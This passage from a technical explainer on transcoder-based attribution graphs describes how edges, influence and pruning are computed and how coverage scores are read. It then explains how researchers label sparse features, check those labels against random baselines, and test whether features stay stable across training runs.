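The source feature $s$ is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$ and has activation $a_s$. The target feature $t$ is at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The vector $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what the source writes to layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the pattern the target detects. The *Jacobian* $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ measures how much each number in the residual stream at the target's location would change if a number at the source's location changed slightly.

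The triangle indicates *stop-gradients*, which hold the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators constant. Holding the MLP outputs constant excludes effects that pass through other features, so the edge measures only the direct effect.

The formula takes everything the source writes before the target's layer, carries it through the frozen model to the target's position, and measures how well it matches the target's pattern. It sums over layers because a CLT feature writes to several of them. For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term.

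The Jacobian is a sum over all the routes information can take through the residual stream and the attention heads. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged. A step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's *OV matrix*, which determines what the head copies. In the DAG example, if a head at the final position gives "Analytics" a weight of 0.6, the step through that head multiplies the "Analytics" vector by 0.6 and by the head's OV matrix.

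Edges from token embeddings and error nodes use the same formula, with the embedding or error vector in place of the activation and decoder. When the target is a logit, the pattern is the token's *unembedding vector*, which converts the final residual stream into that token's score. Hanna and Ameisen first subtract the average unembedding vector, because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities and only a logit's difference from the average matters.

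### Why the incoming edges add up

The residual stream that reaches the target is a sum of everything written earlier, namely embeddings, feature outputs and errors, each carried forward by the frozen model. The target takes the dot product of this sum with its encoder vector, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. The target's input before its threshold is therefore

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

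where $s$ ranges over all sources in earlier layers at the same or earlier positions. If the transcoder has learned biases, as the Qwen3 transcoders do, they add constants that belong to no edge.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for an A in second place receives 3.0 from an "Analytics" feature, 0.6 from an acronym feature, −0.8 from a third feature and 0.4 from error nodes. Its total input is 3.2, and if its threshold is 1, its activation is also 3.2. Without the "Analytics" feature, the input would be 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop to zero. Removing an edge worth 3.0 would therefore lower the activation by 3.2. The edges add up exactly to the feature's input on this run, but they aren't enough on their own to predict the effect of removing one.

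The exactness also applies only to the local replacement model. The edges would still add up exactly if the original model reached its answer in some other way, because the calculation doesn't compare the two models' intermediate steps.

One backward pass gives all the incoming edges of one target. The software places the target's pattern at the point where the target reads the residual stream, runs the gradient backwards, and takes its dot product with what each earlier node wrote. Ameisen and colleagues note that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. To limit it, Hanna and Ameisen attribute from at most 7,500 feature nodes, which they choose by repeatedly estimating which ones matter most. Building a graph then takes seconds for Qwen3 0.6B and a minute or two for the 14B model.

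The researcher also has to decide which outputs to explain. By default, the circuit-tracer library uses the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% of the next-token probability, up to a maximum of ten. Hanna and colleagues also let users attribute from a difference between logits, which is useful for asking why the model chose one answer over another.

### Measuring influence through many steps

An edge covers one step, but a feature can matter to the output mainly through other features. To rank nodes, Ameisen and colleagues calculate *influence*, which includes every path. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target:

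$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

The edges into each node now sum to 1, so each is a share of that node's input. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. Adding up paths of one step, two steps and so on gives the influence matrix:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop and the series ends after a finite number of terms. The entry $B_{t,s}$ is the influence of node $s$ on node $t$. If the graph has several logits, the researcher averages a node's influence on them, weighted by the logits' probabilities.

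A small graph makes this concrete. It has one token embedding, one error node, two features and one logit, and the shares are as follows:

| Target | From the embedding | From F1 | From F2 | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| F2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 |
| Logit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

F2 reaches the logit only through its direct edge, so its influence is 0.70. F1 has a direct edge worth 0.2 and a path through F2 worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so its influence is 0.62. The embedding reaches the logit through F1 and F2, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.566. The error node has a direct edge worth 0.1 and also reaches the logit through F2 and F1, so its influence is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.434.

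The last two figures add up to 1 because every path traced back from the logit must end at either the embedding or the error node, the only nodes with no inputs.

### Pruning the graph

Pruning removes nodes first and then edges. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence by default. It then recalculates each edge's share of its target node's input in the smaller graph and multiplies that share by the target's influence to score the edge. By default, it keeps the top edges that together account for 98% of the total edge score.

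In the small graph, the four influences add up to 2.32. F2, F1 and the embedding account for 81% of that, so an 80% threshold would keep those three and drop the error node. The diagram would show no error, even though 43% of the influence on the logit starts at the error node. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph, so a reader needs the scores as well as the diagram.

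An edge's score also depends on the node it leads to. The embedding supplies 0.1 of F2's input, and the error node supplies 0.1 of the logit's. The edge into F2 scores 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07, while the edge into the logit scores 0.1 because the logit counts as 1. If the researcher skipped node pruning and set the edge threshold to 95%, the value in circuit-tracer's example code, pruning would remove only the edge from the embedding to F2.

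Ameisen and colleagues report that their default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500. They show the effect of different node thresholds on another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
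| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, while pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. The default setting already loses a good deal of coverage to keep the graph readable.

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set them by hand to keep the important paths while keeping the graph a manageable size. Two researchers can therefore publish quite different graphs of the same computation. A published graph should include its thresholds, and a reader who draws a conclusion from a node's absence should check whether the node reappears at a higher threshold.

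The same procedure also works for image generators. In *DifFRACT*, the graphs typically have about 1,000 nodes and 100,000 edges before pruning, even after nodes for different positions are merged.

### What the ranking can hide

Influence does not distinguish positive effects from negative ones. Suppose F1's direct edge to the logit is negative, so that F1 lowers the logit by 0.2 directly and raises it by 0.42 through F2. Its net effect is only 0.22, but its influence is still 0.62. A highly ranked node may therefore have little net effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but this would leave out suppression. A researcher can avoid the problem by checking the signed edges before describing a path.

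A node can also rank highly without affecting the choice between two answers. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the later word "accountant". They measured how much of the influence passed through features for the later word. On prompts that call for "an", this share was larger when the model chose the article correctly. The share was never large, and they explain this by pointing to features that detect the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike. Attributing from the difference between the two logits would reduce the weight of features that raise both equally.

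Influence is calculated from the graph, and a later section covers how well it predicts the effect of changing a feature in the original model.

### Two scores for coverage

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the small graph, it is the embedding's influence, 0.566.

The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. For each node with inputs, it takes the share of input that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares using each node's influence as its weight:

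$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.70 \times 0.7 + 0.62 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.70 + 0.62} \approx 0.81$$

The logit has a weight of 1, and 0.9 of its input comes from features. The other terms are for F2 and F1.

The completeness and replacement scores differ because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose each node in a chain of features, including the logit, gets 10% of its input from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score falls to 0.59 after five steps and 0.35 after ten, because each step back toward the prompt loses 10% of the remaining influence to error. Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths than CLT graphs, which probably explains why the two had similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores in the earlier comparison.

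Completeness can therefore miss differences that matter for a full trace. Zhuo and colleagues scored four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 100 prompts, leaving out those with easily predicted answers. Completeness ranged only from 0.889 to 0.902, while replacement scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.617. Their Cross-Layer TopK method came first on both. The JumpReLU version had poorer reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features. A high replacement score may partly reflect a larger graph, so the number of active features should be reported with it.

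Neither score measures whether the nodes are interpretable. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph containing all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because it leaves no error, but would be unreadable. Gemma Scope had a higher replacement score than neurons, but TopK transcoders, another family, did not.

The same names also refer to *Neuronpedia*'s versions of the scores, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines for a subgraph of features that a user has selected and grouped. These versions count only influence that comes from or passes through the grouped features, so a score of 0.6 for a subgraph is a stronger result than 0.6 for a full graph, and the two shouldn't be compared directly.

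### Selecting features by their estimated effect

Before Anthropic published its method, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built feature graphs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* using SAEs instead of transcoders. They looked for the features behind a model's behaviour across many prompts rather than a single one.

They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Their graphs included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, as the later attribution graphs did. These errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

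The researcher starts by choosing an output measure $m$ and pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the measure could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The *indirect effect* of a node is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the first prompt but the node takes the value $a_{\text{patch}}$ that it has on the second:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

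The effect covers every route through the original model, including changes in attention patterns, which an attribution graph leaves out. Measuring it directly would take a separate run for every node, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in the node's value by the gradient of $m$ on the first prompt. This was accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers, so they used gradients at ten points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate. They averaged the effects over the prompts and kept the nodes and edges above a threshold.

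To judge a circuit $C$, they replaced every node outside it with its average value and measured how much of the behaviour survived. Their *faithfulness* ratio is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the average measure for the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ is the average when every node is replaced. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the selected circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. They also removed the circuit and measured the faithfulness of what was left, which ideally is 0. They called this test "completeness", but it has nothing to do with the completeness score above.

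On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Eliminating the behaviour required removing only a few feature nodes, compared with hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues caution that an error node is a whole vector, so it isn't fairly comparable to a single neuron. When they removed the residual-stream error nodes, performance fell sharply. They also counted coordinates of layer outputs as neurons, a choice that Arora and colleagues later blamed for the large size of neuron circuits, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

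The circuit they interpreted in detail was less complete. To keep the number of labels manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, which preserved only about a fifth of the behaviour (a faithfulness of 0.21). Those nodes gave a readable account of how the model matches a verb to its subject across a relative clause. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause and help carry the singular or plural information to its end, and others promote the matching verb form.

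The faithfulness of 0.21 here can't be compared with the replacement score of 0.61 for an attribution graph, because faithfulness is measured by changing the original model and observing its output, while the replacement score is calculated from the graph's own edges. Ameisen and colleagues also cite work by Joseph Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness measures are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method.

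Marks and colleagues also tested whether the selected features were useful. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the circuit irrelevant to profession, removed them, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing 55 features chosen with the help of gender labels gave the same accuracy on profession. In this small model, people could identify and remove an unwanted influence by reading the features, without data that separated gender from profession.

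## Working out what a feature means and checking the label

Repairing the profession classifier depended on people correctly judging what each of 67 features responded to. Reading an attribution graph takes the same kind of judgement. Training gives a feature an encoder and a decoder but no name, so the label on a box marked "say DAG" is only as reliable as the work done to assign it. Ameisen and colleagues label the features in their graphs by hand. They sometimes start from an automatic label but generally found human labels more reliable.

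### The evidence for a label

A researcher usually begins with the texts on which the feature is most active, with the tokens where it fires highlighted. The viewer that Ameisen and colleagues built also shows texts on which the feature is less active, at steps from its maximum down to zero, and lists the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes and suppresses. This list reflects only the feature's direct effect on the logits, which depends on how well its decoder vector matches each token's unembedding vector. The graph also shows which features feed into this one and which it feeds, which gives the researcher further evidence of its meaning.

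*Input features* fire on a particular token or a group of closely related tokens. They are common in early layers, and the highlighted tokens are usually enough to label them. *Output features* promote a particular token or group of tokens, and researchers label them "say X". They are common in late layers, where the list of promoted tokens is most informative. The list is often uninformative for early features because they affect the output mainly through other features.

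Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a rule to separate features that represent a concept from features that promote a particular output. If the highlighted tokens are content words, such as "Texas", the feature probably represents the concept. If they are function words, such as "in" or "the", the researcher should check what comes next. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in Gemma-2 2B fires on prepositions and articles before place names and promotes "Washington" and "Beijing", so they label it "say capital city". The rule has exceptions. Another feature on the same prompt fires on the names of states, which are content words, but the tokens it promotes most are all forms of "governor" or "govern". A researcher who looked only at the highlighted tokens would think the feature represents states.

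Middle-layer features are more abstract and harder to label, so researchers often look at their neighbours in the graph as well. This can make the reasoning circular. If a researcher labels an unclear feature "Texas" because it sits between "Dallas" and "Austin", the path will look sensible whatever the feature does. The path can count as evidence of a Texas step only if the label is also supported by the texts that activate the feature or by interventions on it.

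### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The texts that activate a feature most strongly are a small and unusual sample of everything it responds to, and the prompt under study may be nothing like them. Ameisen and colleagues found an example when they traced how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One feature in their "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy" than on the name. Someone who read only its strongest examples would label it "synergy" and probably discard it as noise.

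Conversely, a feature's strongest examples can share an obvious theme while its weaker ones are a mixture. Ameisen and colleagues note that small activations are often polysemantic. An early study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), measured the effect on labels, which scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text fragments than on a mix of random and top examples. SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives on the random fragments, especially in early layers.

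The most relevant texts for checking a feature's label in a trace are those on which the feature is about as active as it is on the prompt. If its activation is 20 on its strongest example and 4 on the prompt, the researcher should read texts where it is near 4. If those texts have nothing in common, the label may be accurate for the strongest examples but wrong about the feature's role in this graph.

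A label can also be too broad even when it fits every example. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each feature they might have labelled "say during" fired on only some of the prompts, so each stands for something narrower. They could not have learned this from the list of tokens a feature promotes, because that list doesn't depend on when the feature fires.

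### How a language model writes and scores labels

Nobody can read examples for 30 million features, so researchers use language models to label features and to test the labels. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on a large collection of texts and record where the feature fires.
2. Show a language model some of the most active texts, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
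3. Give a language model the description and further texts, without the recorded activations, and ask it to predict where the feature fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the record.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to carry out the third step. In *simulation*, the language model predicts how active the feature is, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded values. In *detection*, the model picks out the texts that contain a token on which the feature fires. In *fuzzing*, every text has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether those are the tokens on which the feature fires. Detection and fuzzing take much less compute than simulation, and earlier work found that fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores.

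A hypothetical detection test uses 50 texts on which a feature fires and 50 on which it is silent. Given the label "cities in Texas", the language model picks 45 of the firing texts and 20 of the silent ones. The label's *sensitivity*, the share of firing texts picked, is 45/50 = 0.90. Its *specificity*, the share of silent texts not picked, is 30/50 = 0.60. With the label "Dallas", the model picks 20 firing texts and one silent text, so sensitivity is 0.40 and specificity is 0.98. The first label is too broad and the second too narrow, but their overall accuracies of 75% and 69% don't show this.

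Heap and colleagues report a different summary, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the language model rates a randomly chosen text on which the feature fires above a randomly chosen text on which it is silent, so guessing scores 0.5. Any such score also depends on which silent texts are used. The label "place names" would score well if the silent texts were random web pages and badly if they were about cities in Oklahoma.

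Ameisen and colleagues scored their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on two measures that use a language model as the judge. Both scores improved as the dictionary grew, but the team also trained larger dictionaries for longer, so the improvement reflects extra training as well as size. These scores are part of the evidence for ranking CLTs above per-layer transcoders, and both above neurons.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference between neurons and features. It scored MLP neurons, SAE features and transcoder features with a benchmark that includes a test of this kind, and all three fell in a similar range. People who inspected the units found conceptual ones almost as easily among the neurons as among the features. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and scores, so they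 don't settle how much more readable transcoder features are than neurons.

### Labels based on what a feature does

Detection and fuzzing test whether a description predicts when a feature fires, but not what the feature does once it has fired, which is what a graph's edges describe. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that automatic descriptions can fail to match what a unit does under intervention.

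One response is to describe a unit by what activates it on the prompt and how it affects the output. Friedman and Song summarise ADAG, a method from Arora and colleagues that records how strongly each input token contributes to a unit and how much the unit contributes to each output logit. ADAG groups units with similar records, and a language model writes and scores a label for each group. The evidence is different, but a language model still has to interpret it.

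Friedman and Song link features to a known fact by changing that fact in the model. For example, they edit the weights of Gemma-2 2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and use the same CLT to build a graph before and after the edit. Features that disappear may help the model answer "Paris", and features that appear may help it answer "Rome". In the cases they examined, these included features for the history and geography of the old and new answers as well as for their names.

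Most of the raw changes are uninformative. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as having appeared. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features moved on prompts about facts they had not edited and kept only features that moved more than that, which left 14%. They also tested the appearing features by activating groups of them in the unedited model. Before filtering, activating the top 5% raised the logit of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. The method was no better than ranking by influence at lowering the old answer. The edit also made the CLT less accurate on the edited fact, and the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3. The method can identify features that may be connected to a fact, but a feature may appear or disappear partly because the CLT fits the edited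 model less well.

### Annotating a whole graph automatically

Labelling and grouping the nodes of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel and colleagues automated both steps for Gemma-2 2B with per-layer transcoders. For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five activating texts and the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and writes a description of 10 to 35 words. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and makes a final pass to merge, rename or drop groups. It can leave a feature ungrouped. Processing a graph of about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents, and a graph of about 585 nodes roughly 60 cents.

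The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a description of each group and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It then tried to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Grouping | Correct feature (chance 10%) | Correct texts (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% |
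| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature test favours the automatic method because it uses written descriptions of the features, and the pipeline formed its groups from descriptions of the same kind. People also group features by their role on the prompt, which a general description may not reflect. For example, the three "Digital" features share a box because only the D matters. On the activating texts, the human and automatic groups were about equally good.

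Patel and colleagues then ran the pipeline on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. It produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the remaining three, the pipeline missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. This is a good result, on a task where the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for.

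They also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model choose the ten most interesting, and found two worth presenting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text never mentioned water. When sampled further, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features may therefore reflect planning, but the annotation alone is not enough to establish that.

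The pipeline also works on neurons, but on the capitals questions it grouped only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. For the question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group.

### Checking labels against every possible sum

Arithmetic allows a stricter check of a feature's label. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b between 0 and 99, and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. They then plotted each feature's activations on a grid with a on one axis and b on the other. This *operand plot* completely describes when the feature fires at the equals sign within this set of prompts.

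Features with different roles produce different patterns. A feature for sums near a certain value appears as a diagonal band, because a+b is constant along a diagonal. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as a series of diagonal lines covering 1,000 of the 10,000 points. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 appears as a grid of 100 separate points, or 200 if the digits can come in either order.

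The plots revealed many mistakes in labels that the researchers had based on dataset examples alone. They had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what followed it in the texts. This mistake is easy to make because 6 + 9 always gives a sum ending in 5, so every example that activates the feature fits both labels. The labels differ only on sums such as 27 + 48, which ends in 5 but does not activate the feature, so these sums never appear among the activating examples. The researchers also struggled to distinguish features that respond to approximate size at different scales, and some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the dataset.

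The mistake changes how a reader interprets the trace. If the label is "sum ends in 5", the model appears to have already worked out the last digit at that node. With the correct label, the node is an intermediate step, a kind of lookup table that connects a pair of digits to a property of their sum. Ameisen and colleagues also tested this part of the circuit by intervention.

A short calculation shows why the wrong label could not have been right for a feature that reads the two last digits directly. Before its threshold, such a feature's input is a sum of one term for each digit and a constant:

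$$h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c$$

It follows that

$$h(6,9) + h(7,8) = h(6,8) + h(7,9)$$

If the feature fires on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, both terms on the left are above the threshold. Then at least one term on the right must also be above it, so the feature also fires on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums don't end in 5. So the model needs an intermediate step before it can have a feature for the last digit of the sum.

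Patel and colleagues' pipeline missed this kind of structure. They ran it on about 200 addition prompts, which produced 1,885 groups, and had a language model classify the groups' names. Only 12 names described an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to a symbol in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, or to promoting a number in general. Gemma-2 2B may not add in the same way as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but names this broad would not show how it adds. On 20 of the graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

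For most subjects, nobody can list every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling errors to be worse for features related to refusal, where there may be dozens of gradations. A researcher can still use the part of the method that exposed the mistake, testing inputs that fit one plausible label but not another. For a feature labelled "refusal", these could include harmful requests that the model answers, harmless requests that it declines, and texts that discuss refusal without making a request. The results will cover only the alternative labels the researcher thought of. An operand plot is similarly limited because it omits everything the feature does outside arithmetic.

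### Do good scores show that a feature is meaningful?

Heap and colleagues tested automated scores on models with random weights. They took models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the models' activations, and labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

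In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more clearly in the smallest models. This is consistent with an earlier result that Heap and colleagues cite from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

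A likely explanation is that a random network still carries information about which token it received. An SAE can find features that each fire on a single word, and such features are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the *entropy* is

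$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. The interpretability scores did not reflect these differences.

Later comparisons mostly support the warning. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes the same control and reports only slightly higher interpretability scores for the trained model than for the random one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also finds high detection scores for a random GPT-2, although the features did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different starting point. Ye and colleagues scored the neurons of a random Gemma-2 2B directly, without training an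 SAE on them. These neurons averaged 0.679, compared with 0.782 for SAE features and 0.790 for transcoder features from the trained model. A score that looks respectable on its own is therefore not far above what an untrained model can reach.

A related control keeps the trained language model but restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the decoder vectors at random values, kept them close to random values, or fixed the encoder vectors instead. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The results with restricted decoders are especially relevant to attribution graphs, because the decoder determines a feature's effect on the rest of the model. Features can evidently get a good score for when they fire even if the SAE has learned little about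 what effect they should have.

These experiments tested SAEs and neurons, so they don't show that any particular transcoder's features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues also say their result does not mean that SAEs fail to learn real features from trained models. But a high average score cannot establish that an SAE has learned them, so anyone who reports one should also report the same score for a random baseline.

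### What a meaningful label requires

A label should be specific and sensitive, hold at different activation strengths, and fit the feature's effect. For example, Patel and colleagues found that their "Texas" feature on the Dallas prompt fires on mentions of Texas and places there, and promotes "Texas", "TX" and "Texan".

To test specificity, a researcher would try texts about Oklahoma or Louisiana, which should not activate the feature. If they do, "southern states" may be a better label. To test sensitivity, the researcher would try texts about Texas that differ from the top examples, such as a description of the state that never names it, and check that the feature activates. To test consistency, they would sample texts on which the feature is about as active as it is on the Dallas prompt, and check that these also concern Texas. The promoted tokens already fit the label, but the feature's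 strongest outgoing edges should fit it too. Suppressing the feature in the original model should make "Austin" less likely. The researcher could also check whether a similar feature appears in another training run.

A failure of sensitivity is often tolerable when the aim is to explain one answer. A feature that represents Texas in only some contexts can still do so on the prompt being studied, and the label becomes a problem only if someone uses it to predict when the feature will fire on other prompts. A failure of specificity or consistency is more serious, because the feature may represent something else in the graph being studied. Ameisen and colleagues say that their labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when features fire, but that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure. The precision a label needs depends on the claim. A coarse label is enough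 to say that the Dallas graph passes through something related to Texas, but not to distinguish a feature for adding 6 and 9 from one that represents the sum ending in 5.

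## Checking that a feature is a stable unit, and grouping features

A feature can have an accurate label and still depend on the random numbers that training started from. A second run that starts from different numbers may divide the same activations into different features, so a path through a node that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the model. Features that do reappear may be much narrower than the concept a researcher wants to trace, which is why published diagrams usually show groups of features.

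### Training the dictionary again

To measure *seed stability*, researchers retrain the dictionary on the same data with a different random seed, which sets the starting values. For each feature in the first dictionary, they find the feature in the second with the most similar decoder vector. The two usually count as a match if the cosine similarity of these vectors is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Vectors are rarely this close by chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

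According to Lim and colleagues, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B with two different seeds and found that the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures the stability of each feature. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs it reappeared in. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

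These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active features on each token, with $k$ set to 64. Lim and colleagues varied $k$ in SAEs for Pythia-70M, with 8,192 features and three seeds for each setting. After training on 1 billion tokens, about 64% of the features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. Most features at $k = 256$ never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. The GPT-2 study also found that stability fell as $k$ rose. This may be because more active features allow more ways of dividing up the same vector.

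The 64% and the 52% are based on different standards of stability. Lim and colleagues called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. A feature with an 80% chance of reappearing would pass that test 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but it would almost never meet the other standard of reappearing in 95% of 95 runs. Both studies also used the same data order for every run, which probably makes matches more likely.

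Small dictionaries can be much more stable. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an SAE with 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types. They trained it five times and found matches for 93.3% of the features on average.

The results so far are for SAEs, but the evidence on transcoders is similar. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders and found that most features had no match, especially in the larger dictionaries. The effect of $k$ is harder to apply to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), because their L0 is the total number of active features across all layers. An L0 of 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore far sparser than $k = 256$ at a single layer.

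### What the unstable features contain

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, so counting them overstates their importance. In the GPT-2 study, the average stable feature fired on 0.44% of tokens and the average unstable one on 0.18%. Combining these rates with each group's share of the dictionary gives an estimate of about 38 stable features and 3 unstable ones among the 64 active on a typical token.

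The researchers also removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features made the reconstruction and the next-token predictions considerably worse. Removing four times as many unstable features, to allow for their lower frequency, had little effect. These are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter on the prompt being traced.

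A feature's description gives some indication of whether the feature is stable. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions. A node described as detecting a word fragment or a pattern of capital letters therefore needs more checking than one described as detecting a grammatical construction.

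Measuring stability also helps where interpretability scores fail, as with the random GPT-2 mentioned earlier, whose SAE features rarely reappeared.

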